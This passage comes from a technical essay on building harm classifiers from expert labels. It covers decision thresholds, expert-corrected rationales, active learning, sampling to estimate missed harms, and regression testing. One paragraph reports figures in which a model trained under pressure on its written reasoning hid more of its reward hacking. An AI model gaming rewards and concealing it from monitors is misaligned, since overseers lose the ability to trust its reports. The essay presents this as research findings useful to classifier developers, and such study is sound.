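One classifier can serve two purposes with different thresholds. Suppose missing a user at risk is nine times as bad as showing a helpline banner needlessly. The threshold for the banner is then 0.10. For a message to the user's mother, the company might consider a false alarm as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 0.50. If the Bayes estimate for a conversation is 0.20, as for the blood-thinner reply, the user sees the banner and the mother receives no message.

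Adjusting the labels to avoid missing harm would make the classifier's predictions harder to interpret. For example, a company might always keep the most severe of three ratings. If 20% of psychiatrists would call a kind of conversation harmful, at least one of three chosen at random will do so 49% of the time, and a classifier trained on these labels will predict 0.49. The company would need the original votes, or a fresh set of checked cases, to work out what that number means.

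In the formula, p is the probability of harm, but a soft-label classifier's output is closer to the share of experts who would call the case harmful. Using that share as p treats every expert's standard as equally likely to be right. A company may be willing to make that assumption, but it should be aware that it is doing so.

Changing a classifier's threshold makes it stricter or more lenient, but doesn't let a company choose between experts who look for different things. Suppose one psychiatrist flags only conversations that mention a plan, and another flags only those that mention a recent bereavement. A classifier trained on their soft labels gives 0.5 to conversations with either sign alone, so every threshold flags both groups or neither. If the classifier had a separate output for each psychiatrist, the company could apply whichever standard the owner of its rubric chose.

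## Expert correction of a model's reasoning

A combined label tells a classifier which verdict to give but not why. Many risk classifiers also write a rationale before the verdict, and an expert can correct that too. Suppose a classifier reads the reply about leaving off a blood thinner for a few weeks and writes four steps:

1. The user takes a blood thinner and has bruises.
2. The reply suggests that she could stop the tablets for a few weeks.
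3. Stopping a blood thinner can cause severe bleeding.
4. The reply is harmful.

The verdict is right, but step 3 reverses the risk. Without the tablets she is less likely to bleed and more likely to have a clot, which could cause a stroke. A classifier that relied on this reason might approve the same advice when the user shows no sign of bleeding. A physician could respond in four ways.

| Form of feedback | What the physician supplies | Drawback |
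|---|---|---|
| Rationale written from scratch | "The tablets prevent clots. After weeks without them she could have a stroke, and the reply doesn't send her to her doctor first. Harmful." | Takes the most time |
| Edited rationale | Keeps steps 1, 2 and 4, and changes step 3 to "Stopping a blood thinner can let a clot form and cause a stroke" | The physician may overlook what the draft leaves out |
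| Verdict on each step | Right, right, wrong, right | Doesn't supply the correct reason |
| Free-text critique | "You have the danger backwards. The risk is a clot, not a bleed." | Needs converting into something a model can train on |

Step verdicts need their own rubric. Step 4, for example, is true, but the model inferred it from a false step, so two physicians could reasonably mark it differently.

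### How each form enters training

A rationale that a physician has written or edited can serve directly as the text to imitate. The model receives the input x and learns to write the rationale r and then the verdict y, with cross-entropy on every token:

L = −Σ_t log p(r_t | x, r_<t) − log p(y | x, r)

Here r_t is the t-th token of the rationale and r_<t is everything before it. A 100-token rationale contributes 100 terms to the loss and a one-word verdict contributes one, so most of the training is on the rationale's wording. In an edited draft, most of those terms are small because the model generated the words. A token the model gave a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the loss, while the physician's "clot" adds 3.00 if the model gave it 5%.

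A joint loss treats the label and the rationale as separate outputs for the same input:

L = −log p(y | x) − λ Σ_t log p(r_t | x, r_<t)

The weight λ sets how much the rationale counts. The verdict no longer comes after the rationale, so the deployed classifier can skip generating it to save compute.

Step verdicts usually train a second model, called a reward model, which estimates the probability s_k that an expert would accept step k. With c_k equal to 1 for an accepted step and 0 for a rejected one, its loss is

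L = −Σ_k [c_k log s_k + (1 − c_k) log(1 − s_k)]

The classifier then writes new rationales, and reinforcement learning makes those with high scores more likely. In the simplest version, the loss for one rationale is

L = −(R − b) log p(r, y | x)

where R is its reward and b is the average reward. Much depends on how the developer turns step scores into R. Suppose the four steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.95, and the average reward is 0.60. If R is the mean of the scores, it is 0.75, and training reinforces the whole rationale, including the mistake. If R is the lowest score, it is 0.10, and training discourages it. A reward for the right verdict alone would also reinforce the mistake.

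The physician's edit also yields a preference pair, with the corrected rationale r⁺ preferred to the original r⁻. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

L = −log σ(β[log(p(r⁺|x)/p_ref(r⁺|x)) − log(p(r⁻|x)/p_ref(r⁻|x))])

where σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), p_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets how much a given change in the probabilities counts. The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.31 once the log-probability of the corrected rationale has risen by 5 and that of the original has fallen by 5. The words before the first edit are the same in both rationales and cancel out, so training concentrates on what the physician changed.

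*ReasoningShield* (2025) and GuardReasoner, a family of risk classifiers that reason before giving a verdict, both use ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO. But according to Na's *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), GuardReasoner's preference pairs favour reasoning that ends in the correct verdict. Such pairs would not correct step 3.

None of these losses can use a critique directly. A developer can have a model rewrite its reasoning to address the critique, then use the rewrite as a text to imitate or as one half of a preference pair. Alternatively, the developer can attach the critique to the original reasoning and train on both.

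### CARF: notes on the model's mistakes

Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, tried attaching critiques. Their classifier screens scientific papers, not risks. It reads a title and abstract and decides whether the paper might belong in a review of how researchers establish causes of death, for instance by interviewing relatives. The task has some of the same features as risk classification. Only about a fifth of the papers are eligible, the criteria need interpretation, and a miss costs more than a false alarm, because a reviewer later reads every included paper in full. The team proceeded as follows:

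1. Three experts screened 5,263 records, with one expert per record. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters screened them too, without seeing the experts' decisions, and the experts rechecked the 2,104 records on which it disagreed.
2. The same model then acted as a teacher. It wrote reasoning and a decision for each training paper, again blind. It matched the experts' checked decision on 2,487 papers and differed on 1,346.
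3. For each of the 1,346 disagreements, an expert read the teacher's reasoning and wrote a note on what was wrong with it.
4. The team fine-tuned a student model with 14 billion parameters, using LoRA. For a disagreement, the target text was the teacher's flawed reasoning, the expert's note and the right decision. For an agreement, it was the teacher's reasoning and decision as they stood.

The loss covers the whole target, so the student learns to write the mistake as well as the correction.

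The table gives results on 1,000 other papers, 166 of them eligible. "Labels only" is the same student trained on decisions without reasoning. "Uncorrected teacher" is the student trained on the teacher's blind reasoning and decisions. "Teacher told the answer" is an earlier attempt in which the teacher explained decisions it had been given. The team only prompted the three large commercial and open models. PubMedBERT is a small model with a classification layer.

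| Model | Eligible papers missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARF, all 1,346 notes | 6 | 119 | 0.964 | 0.573 | 0.719 |
| CARF, 500 notes | 6 | 137 | 0.964 | 0.539 | 0.691 |
| CARF, 100 notes | 13 | 108 | 0.922 | 0.586 | 0.717 |
| Labels only | 15 | 106 | 0.910 | 0.588 | 0.714 |
| Teacher told the answer | 7 | 178 | 0.958 | 0.472 | 0.632 |
| Uncorrected teacher | 6 | 325 | 0.964 | 0.330 | 0.492 |
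| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 149 | 0.940 | 0.511 | 0.662 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13 | 123 | 0.922 | 0.554 | 0.692 |
| Claude Sonnet-5 | 13 | 117 | 0.922 | 0.567 | 0.702 |
| PubMedBERT | 45 | 56 | 0.729 | 0.684 | 0.706 |

CARF found nine more eligible papers than the model trained on labels only, but it also raised 13 more false alarms. An expert who didn't know which model had included which paper rated 83 of CARF's false alarms as clearly ineligible, against 80 of the labels-only model's, and the rest as borderline, so most of the increase came from borderline papers. However, the F1 scores are almost equal, each result comes from a single training run, and a lower threshold might have given the labels-only model the same recall.

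Correct labels, rather than the notes, probably explain most of the drop from 325 false alarms to 119. Agarwal and colleagues say the comparison isolates what expert reasoning adds, but the uncorrected student also learned the teacher's decisions, 35% of which differed from the experts'. The version with 100 notes had the right decisions throughout and raised only 108 false alarms. The notes may have helped recall, since the student missed 13 papers with 100 notes and 6 with 500. A version with correct decisions and no notes would have separated the two effects.

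Developers of risk classifiers often give the teacher model the answer, as happened in one of these attempts. Ferrao and colleagues had a model write reasoning to support each label, and Na describes GuardReasoner's training reasoning in similar terms. A teacher that knows the answer can write an argument for it even if the text doesn't support it. The student whose teacher knew the answer had expert notes on only 66 papers, so the fairest comparison is with the 100-note version, which had a much higher F1 (0.717 against 0.632) but lower recall.

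Training on corrected mistakes also taught the student to correct itself. On 271 of the 834 ineligible papers, it first leaned towards inclusion and then reconsidered, and it wrongly included only 3 of them (1.1%). It wrongly included 20.6% of the ineligible papers it did not reconsider. But it also reconsidered 11 eligible papers and wrongly rejected 4 of them, out of 6 eligible papers it missed in total. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the notes, most of which had overturned a decision to include a paper. If physicians mostly corrected false alarms, a risk classifier might similarly learn to favour "safe" when it reconsiders.

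### Tests on risk classifiers

Few experiments directly test whether training on reasoning improves risk classifiers, and the closest ones don't involve experts correcting a model. Na fine-tuned the same small language model on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, once with the reasoning and verdicts and once with the verdicts alone. F1 averaged 81.35 with the reasoning and 81.42 without it. On T5, an older type of model, adding the reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na suspects that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help more where a policy has several conditions that depend on each other.

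Reasoning seemed to make a classifier catch fewer harmful texts at a strict threshold. Na set thresholds so that each classifier raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. A classifier trained only on labels then caught 44.8% of harmful texts, and a reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. The reasoning classifier's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank the cases in between. The two classifiers also have different architectures, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

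In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) found that reasoning classifiers stayed competitive when trained on significantly fewer examples than classifiers that did not reason. This matters when the labels come from psychiatrists. However, Na's labels-only classifier also used data efficiently, reaching an F1 of 81.43 with a quarter of it. In the WildGuardMix experiment, the gain from human-written reasons, the students' intent sentences, was small enough to be due to chance.

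### When rationales hurt

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on 18 tasks, with and without rationales. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the team kept only those that led to the right answer. Adding rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on four sets of maths problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy fell by 9 points on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and the drop was still 5 points after the team searched for better training settings.

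Rationales tended to hurt on easy tasks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line that relates the effect to the accuracy of a model trained on labels alone. The printed formula lacks a minus sign that their findings require. With it, the line is

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy with labels alone

This predicts a gain of 19 points for a task at 60% accuracy and a loss for any task above 84%. None of the tasks concerned risk, so the 84% threshold is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a risk classifier that already learns well from labels has little to gain.

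The rationales lowered accuracy because of their content, not their length or format. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless tokens of equal length on three tasks, accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone. They also read 100 cases that the model trained on rationales got wrong and the model trained on labels got right. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, irrelevant in 18 and only a repetition of the question in 23. In the other 2, the answer contradicted the reasoning.

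Training a model on reasons written by experts can still make it perform worse. Agarwal and colleagues cite Bio-SIEVE, an earlier model for screening papers. A version trained on both reviewers' decisions and their reasons for excluding papers did worse than one trained on decisions alone. Its developers attributed this partly to reasons that relied on the full paper, while the model saw only the abstract. The same problem arises when a psychiatrist uses a patient's history to explain a label, but the classifier sees only one message.

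Experts' reasons can also be too short. *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025) found that fine-tuning directly on engineers' concise explanations lowered performance, so the researchers used an LLM to expand them into fuller reasoning. A physician's note containing only "clot risk" may need similar expansion, followed by a check that the LLM hasn't invented anything.

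Evidence from other settings is mixed. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), adding human-written rationales to the prompt, without any training, raised one model's F1 by 18% and lowered another's by 24%. LLM-written rationales helped more reliably. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that such explanations significantly improved models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

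Rationales can also make a model's confidence more trustworthy. Zhu and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy better with rationales than with labels alone on 12 of the 18 tasks, including at least five where accuracy fell. Na's result may differ because the two measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten rationales and counted how many ended in the same answer. Na used the probability of the verdict after a single rationale, which will probably be near 1 for "harmful" if the rationale has just supported that verdict. A company that needs a usable threshold could average over several rationales, at several times the cost.

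### Right verdicts with bad reasons

CARF's experts wrote no notes on the 2,487 cases (65% of the training data) where the teacher's decision matched theirs. The case with the blood-thinner rationale would have been one of these, and the student would have learned to copy that rationale.

Such rationales may be common. When the teacher knew the verified decision and had to support it, experts found something to correct in 66 of the 200 rationales they reviewed. Reasoning written to fit a known answer may be worse than reasoning written without one, but if the same share of the 2,487 rationales were faulty, about 820 would have gone into training uncorrected.

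Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, used automated judges to check rationales from classifiers that judge images combined with text, and found a similar problem. When one 7-billion-parameter model reasoned without special methods, 19% to 27% of the visual details it mentioned, depending on the dataset, had no support in the image. On one dataset, a method that let the model inspect parts of the image raised accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%, but its score for explaining the harm correctly fell from 72.7 to 65.3. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) also found that LLM-written rationales for detecting misinformation often contained irrelevant reasons or lacked needed ones, even when the verdict was right.

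The objection therefore holds, but the company can partly address it with little expert work. If experts read a random 200 of the cases where the verdicts agree, the company can estimate the share of faulty rationales to within about seven percentage points. It can then decide whether to correct more rationales or train on labels alone for those cases.

### Experts who start from a draft

An expert who edits a model's rationale may leave in reasoning she wouldn't have written herself. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. It collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to common-sense questions, and the ratings shifted when people also read an LLM's argument for or against the answer. These raters weren't experts correcting a draft. Physicians may be more confident in their own field, which could make them harder to sway, but risk judgements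 are also less clear-cut than common sense.

In CARF, 114 of the 1,346 reviews (8%) changed the original screening decision. Some of these changes must have corrected real mistakes, since the teacher model flagged 11 of 14 known labelling errors in a separate check. Others may have happened because a fluent argument swayed the expert, but it's unclear from the data how many. The test set labels may also be biased towards the teacher. Experts rechecked a record only if the teacher disagreed with its label, so nearly any change would have brought the label closer to the teacher's answer. Because the student learned from the same teacher, this may have inflated its score.

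The risk varies across the four forms of feedback. A physician who writes from scratch sees no draft. One who marks or edits steps concentrates on what the draft says, and might fix the clot in step 3 without noticing that the draft never mentions that the advice to call a doctor is missing. A company can reduce the risk by recording the expert's label and a one-line reason before showing the draft.

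It can also measure the effect by showing experts a draft that argues for "safe" in a random half of cases and no draft in the other half. It would need about 350 cases in each half to detect a rise in "safe" labels from 30% to 40%.

### Does the verdict depend on the reasons?

The physician corrects step 3 so that the classifier will look for the danger of a clot, but training on that correction might change only what the classifier writes. Na had a reasoning classifier redo its reasoning several times for each text, and the majority verdict changed on only 5% of texts. Na also trained a probe, a simple model that estimates the probability of harm from the classifier's internal state. The estimate was about 0.67 near the start of the reasoning and still 0.67 when the classifier reached its verdict. Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a decision the classifier has already made.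 The stable verdicts alone would be weak evidence for this, because a classifier that writes the same argument each time should reach the same verdict. The probe's result is stronger evidence, although an early leaning could still be open to revision.

The results from CARF's version with 100 notes suggest the same. In roughly 1,250 of its training examples, the teacher's reasoning reached a different decision from the correct one that directly followed it. This should have hurt a student that relied heavily on its reasoning, but the student's F1 was almost the same as with all the notes. However, the full version's self-corrections did coincide with different decisions, though Agarwal and colleagues caution that this is only an association.

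Rewarding approved reasoning could further weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its verdict. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, talk of reward hacking (gaming the grading) fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Step-level rewards and preference pairs also put pressure on what a model writes, so a developer who uses them has more reason to check whether the verdict follows from the written reasoning.

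One way to check whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning is to change the reasoning and let the classifier finish. If someone replaces the corrected step 3 with "Stopping this medicine for a few weeks carries no risk" and the verdict is still "harmful", the step probably didn't determine it. It is more practical to test the classifier on new cases where the bad reason and the good one lead to different verdicts, such as the same advice to a user who has no bruises. If corrected reasoning improves these verdicts more than the same number of extra labels would, it is worth paying for, even if the classifier doesn't use the text it writes. If only the wording improves, the company shouldn't give the reasoning to human reviewers as an explanation of the verdict.

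## Choosing cases for experts and retraining in rounds

Experts have limited time to write labels or correct a model's reasoning, so a company has to choose which cases to show them. Random sampling works poorly when harm is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of user prompts, so 2,000 random prompts would contain fewer than one case on average. Experts would have to read about a million prompts to find 400 cases. If each review cost $9.17, as one clinician's did in Rwanda, the total would be more than $9 million.

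In active learning, the developer trains a classifier on the existing labels, uses it to help select unlabelled cases for experts to label, then retrains it with the new labels and repeats.

### Uncertainty, diversity and disagreement

Uncertainty sampling selects the cases whose predicted probability of harm is closest to 0.5. Training on either label for such a case shifts the prediction noticeably, while a "safe" label on a case the model already scores at 0.01 changes almost nothing. However, experts never see a dangerous reply that the model confidently rates as safe, and the method may select many versions of the same borderline message.

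Diversity sampling spreads the selection over different kinds of text, for example by grouping similar texts into clusters and taking a few from each. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant for building an expert-labelled test set. A small model learns to recognise items that resemble those already in the set, and experts label the items that don't. The drawback is that many unfamiliar cases are harmless.

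A developer can also train several models and select the cases on which they disagree. One measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(single prediction)

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a prediction p. If two models both predict 0.5, their disagreement is zero. The text may simply be ambiguous, and one more label would teach them little. If one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement is 0.37. The models have learned different rules, and an expert's label can show which one is right. This method misses any case that all the models get wrong in the same way.

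### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Markov and colleagues compared their mixture of random, high-scoring and uncertain texts with random sampling alone. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 samples of production traffic, and the team added about 2,000 of them to the training set.

About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or about 37 and two examples in 2,000. After three rounds, the classifier trained on the selected samples performed better in every category than the one trained on random samples.

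Labels from real traffic were especially valuable for detecting self-harm. The team measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Training on about 90,000 public examples gave a score of 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it only to 0.086, but adding a further 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621.

Selecting for harm can also lead a classifier to treat harmless phrases as harmful. An early version sometimes classified the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were undesired. Those examples came from a public dataset, but a company that collects only high-scoring texts would create the same imbalance. Training data collected this way for a suicide classifier might include few harmless conversations about bereavement. The randomly selected texts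 in the mixture help prevent this.

### Google's ads-safety procedure

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a way to train classifiers for unsafe ads on a few hundred expert labels. It works as follows:

1. An LLM that nobody has fine-tuned for the task labels a large set of ads, using a prompt that describes, say, clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in real traffic are clickbait, and the LLM misses many of them.
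2. An algorithm clusters the ads labelled clickbait and, separately, the ads labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two.
3. Within each overlapping pair of clusters, the system finds ads that lie close together but have opposite labels.
4. Experts label these ads. If there are too many, the system favours pairs that cover a larger part of the range of ads.
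5. The team splits the experts' labels at random into a test set and a tuning set. It measures how well the experts agree with each other and with the model, then fine-tunes the model.
6. The tuned model starts the next round. The process ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

In medical advice, a pair might be "leave the tablets off for a few weeks" and "leave the tablets off on the morning of your operation, as your surgeon told you". The wording is similar, but a physician would object only to the first. Such pairs show the model where the decision boundary should lie.

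Krause and Chang compared this process with fine-tuning on about 100,000 crowd labels for each of two tasks. They used two small Gemini models, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. The last four rows of the table give each model's kappa with the experts.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa between crowd and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Expert labels used for tuning | 400–450 | 250 |
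| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably on both tasks, while the smaller one barely changed. All the models stopped improving well below the level at which the experts agreed with each other. Krause and Chang treat that level as a ceiling, although a model can in principle exceed it.

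### What caused the improvement?

The expert and crowd training sets differed in more than their annotators, so the result doesn't prove that a few expert labels are better than many crowd labels. The process also selected cases near the boundary and raised the share of positive examples from about 5% to about 40%. The crowd sets contained roughly 5,000 positive labels each and the expert sets 100 to 180, so the number of positives fell by a factor of about 30 to 50, while the total fell by a factor of 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no scores.

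The test also favoured the models trained on expert labels. Its cases were selected in the same way as their training cases, and experts labelled both. The crowd-trained models had learned from ordinary ads, labelled by crowd workers with their own standards. Nobody outside Google can tell from these results which model would do better on ordinary traffic, where more than 99% of ads are benign and false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags.

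Changing the class balance also distorts a classifier's probabilities. If a company picks its harmful and safe training examples at random within each category, it can correct for the balance afterwards:

true odds = predicted odds × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in training)

If 40% of training examples are harmful but only 1% of traffic is, a predicted probability of 0.80 corresponds to a true probability of about 6%. Correcting for this difference in rates fails if the company picked training cases near the decision boundary, because these differ from typical harmful and safe cases. The company then has to set the threshold on a sample of real traffic.

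The test sets were also small, with about 250 cases for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. If the larger model flagged about 40% of the cases, the 95% confidence interval for its kappa would be roughly 0.45 to 0.67 on the easier task (kappa 0.56) and 0.23 to 0.53 on the harder one (kappa 0.38). The gain on the harder task could therefore be partly luck. The post also doesn't give the models' scores before fine-tuning, so the smaller model may have learned little from either set of labels.

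The following comparisons would separate the effects.

| Comparison to add | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| The same selected ads with crowd labels | The effect of expert labels |
| Expert labels on equally many ads, 40% positive but not near the boundary | The effect of choosing boundary cases |
| Expert labels on equally many boundary ads, 5% positive | The effect of class balance |
| The models before fine-tuning | Whether either training set helped |
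| A second test on random ads | Whether the gain carries over to ordinary traffic |

Google could probably have made the comparison with crowd labels easily. Krause and Chang measured the crowd's agreement with the experts on the selected ads, so crowd labels for those ads already existed.

Krause and Chang report that labels need a pairwise kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. This is a useful observation from people who run such systems, but the experiment doesn't establish a cut-off. The larger model still improved on the harder task, where the experts' kappa was 0.78. Kappa also falls as positive cases get rarer, so experts who pass 0.8 on a set that is 40% positive could fall far short of it on ordinary traffic. A strict rule would exclude many clinical panels, probably including the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI. Krause and Chang promised another post on reaching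 that quality consistently, but Google does not appear to have published it by December 2026.

### Experiments that vary one thing at a time

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) come closer to making the missing comparisons. They trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, and separately varied the source of the labels, the selection method and the number of labels.

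The selection test started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. None of the four active-learning methods reliably beat random sampling. Selecting the most uncertain comments had the most consistent advantage, but it was tiny. With human labels, its F1 averaged 0.658 over the rounds, compared with 0.647 for random sampling.

The likely reason is that an LLM had already narrowed 277,902 comments to 25,974 about immigration. More than a fifth of these were hostile, and the team raised that share further in the sample for human labelling, so even random selection found many of them. In OpenAI's experiment, random sampling found very few harmful examples. The two results suggest that much of active learning's benefit comes from finding rare harm rather than the most instructive cases. A company might get most of that benefit from a cheap filter followed by random sampling,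 provided the filter doesn't discard the subtle cases.

In the comparison of label sources, human labels did not consistently produce better classifiers. On the same 3,800 comments, GPT-5.2's labels produced a clearly better classifier than crowd labels with one of four base models (an F1 of 0.760 against 0.726) and about the same result with the other three. This may not hold for expert labels in specialist fields, because the study had no training set labelled by experts and recognising hostility takes less specialist knowledge than recognising a dangerous drug combination.

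LLM labels may make later rounds of uncertainty sampling less effective. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's full set of labels had confidence above 90% on 11% to 30% of their errors, depending on the base model, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Experts who review only uncertain cases would miss these errors. The LLM-labelled set was more than six times as large as the human-labelled set, which may account for part of the difference.

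Crowd labels can be closer to expert labels than they were in Google's experiment. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 test comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert's kappa was 0.73 with the crowd's majority label and averaged 0.65 with individual crowd workers. Majority voting had removed some individual errors, and the workers had answered two simple questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement among the crowd workers had been very low in an early trial with a single broad question. A company could try majority voting and simpler questions before paying for more experts, at least where the task requires no professional knowledge.

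Google researchers tested example selection without fine-tuning a classifier in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They generated images near the boundary of a safety policy and had AI models label them. For each image to be classified, they put the four most similar labelled images into an LLM's prompt. With the policy alone, the LLM missed 41.3% of unsafe images in a public test set. It missed 29.7% with examples from a pool of 350 ordinary images, and 24.5% with examples from a pool of 50 images on which models had disagreed.

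This suggests that the choice of examples matters even when the labels come from the same source. But the team had chosen the test images because an earlier model misclassified them, and it acknowledges that a pool of 50 ordinary images would have made a fairer comparison. On real ads, under a policy that Google had refined repeatedly, the disagreement examples lowered the miss rate by only 2.8 percentage points compared with the policy alone, while ordinary examples raised it by 1.4 points.

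Cases that are hard for models may also divide experts. Two experts disagreed on 24 of 100 images selected for model disagreement and on 17 of 100 other images. The difference could be due to chance, but a company should expect boundary cases to need more adjudication than ordinary ones.

### Reviewing flagged and unflagged traffic

After deployment, the easiest source of new labels is the conversations that the classifier flags, because people already review many of them. Reviewing these conversations can identify false alarms, but not the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and experts confirm 600 as harmful. Its precision is 60%, but its recall depends on how many of the unflagged conversations are harmful, which can't be determined from the flagged ones. If 100 are harmful, recall is 86%, and if 1,000 are, it is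 only 38%.

Retraining on this queue alone can make the classifier worse. Experts can only change verdicts from harmful to safe, so every correction pushes the model towards leniency. Suppose the classifier misses dangerous advice to stop a blood thinner. No expert sees that advice, the next training set contains no example of it, and the retrained classifier misses it again. In the audit of Ash, clinicians found the 80 missed conversations only because the auditors had also looked at conversations the live classifier hadn't flagged.

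The company therefore has to review some unflagged conversations too, and record each conversation's chance of selection. It can then estimate how common harm is:

share of harmful conversations = Σ (y_i / π_i) / Σ (1 / π_i)

Here y_i is 1 if experts find conversation i harmful and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the conversation's chance of selection. A conversation with a one in 500 chance of selection represents 500 conversations. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations the classifier flagged, since this could influence their labels much as a drafted rationale can.

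Suppose the company reviews 2,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and finds two harmful ones. At that rate, about 1,000 of the unflagged conversations are harmful, so the estimated recall is 38%. But with only two cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 14% to 83%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes such samples more informative. Its system is more likely to select items with many views or high risk scores, but every item has some chance of being selected. The system then corrects the estimate for these unequal chances. For the same number of labels, using risk scores yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations as selecting by views alone.

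Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, selecting items in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but selecting in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With the fourth power, a harmful item with a low score has such a small chance of selection that finding one changes the estimate greatly.

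Mistaken "harmful" labels matter here as much as they do in training data. If the company's reviewers wrongly flagged just 0.1% of safe conversations, they would make about two false alarms among the 2,000 unflagged ones, as many as the harms they reported. A second expert should check every harm found in unflagged traffic. Dobi and colleagues also give a correction for reviewers with a known recall r and false-alarm rate f:

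true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

User reports and appeals provide further evidence, but users decide which cases to raise, so these cases aren't a random sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that such records can still be used to bound a system's quality. If the classifier correctly flagged 600 conversations and users reported another 200 that experts confirmed as harmful, at least 800 conversations were harmful, so recall is at most 600/800, or 75%. This limit holds however few users report problems, as long as the 600 include every harmful conversation the company caught and both counts use the same period and rubric. For medical advice, true recall will often be well below the limit, because users may not know that an answer is dangerous.

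### When the rubric changes

Changing a rubric can make previously correct labels wrong. Suppose a company's old rubric allowed replies that suggest pausing a medicine, but a revision classes them as harmful. If the training set keeps 200 old replies labelled "safe" and adds 50 new ones labelled "harmful", training with cross-entropy moves the predicted probability of harm for such replies towards 0.20. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would still pass most of them.

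Every label therefore needs a record of the rubric version that the annotator used. Pinterest keeps such records. Tian and colleagues report that when a policy changes, experts relabel the existing test set under the new policy, and the team counts how many labels change in each direction. This shows the effect of the new policy before anyone alters a model or prompt. The team then judges every model and human reviewer against only the new labels.

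For training data, the company can search for old cases that the revision might affect and have experts relabel them. Relabelling a small random sample of the remaining cases would show whether the search missed many. Small expert-labelled training sets are much cheaper to relabel in full. At $9.17 per judgement, two clinicians could relabel all 400 cases in a set for about $7,300, while having one clinician relabel 100,000 cases would cost $917,000.

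### Testing each new version

Retraining can fix one kind of error and introduce another, so developers run each new version on a regression test, a fixed set of expert-labelled cases that are never used for training. Suppose the test contains 200 harmful conversations, and the new version catches four that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one caught. The net loss of six could easily be due to chance, but an expert can read the ten new misses in an afternoon and look for a pattern. If eight of them involve pregnant users, retraining has probably made the classifier worse at detecting harm in such conversations.

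A fixed test gradually stops resembling real traffic, so Tian and colleagues run two checks on the LLM that labels content at Pinterest. They periodically repeat an old test with the same model, prompt and cases, so a changed score points to a technical fault. They also test the LLM on the newest expert-labelled cases, where a lower score suggests it is not keeping up with new kinds of content.

The newest cases can also be harder, especially if active learning selected them. A classifier may catch 90% of harms in one round's cases and 80% in the next without having got worse. The company can check by running the old version on the new cases too. To estimate performance in use, it needs a separate sample of live traffic in which each case's chance of selection is known.

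## A documented case: the UK harmful-advice classifier

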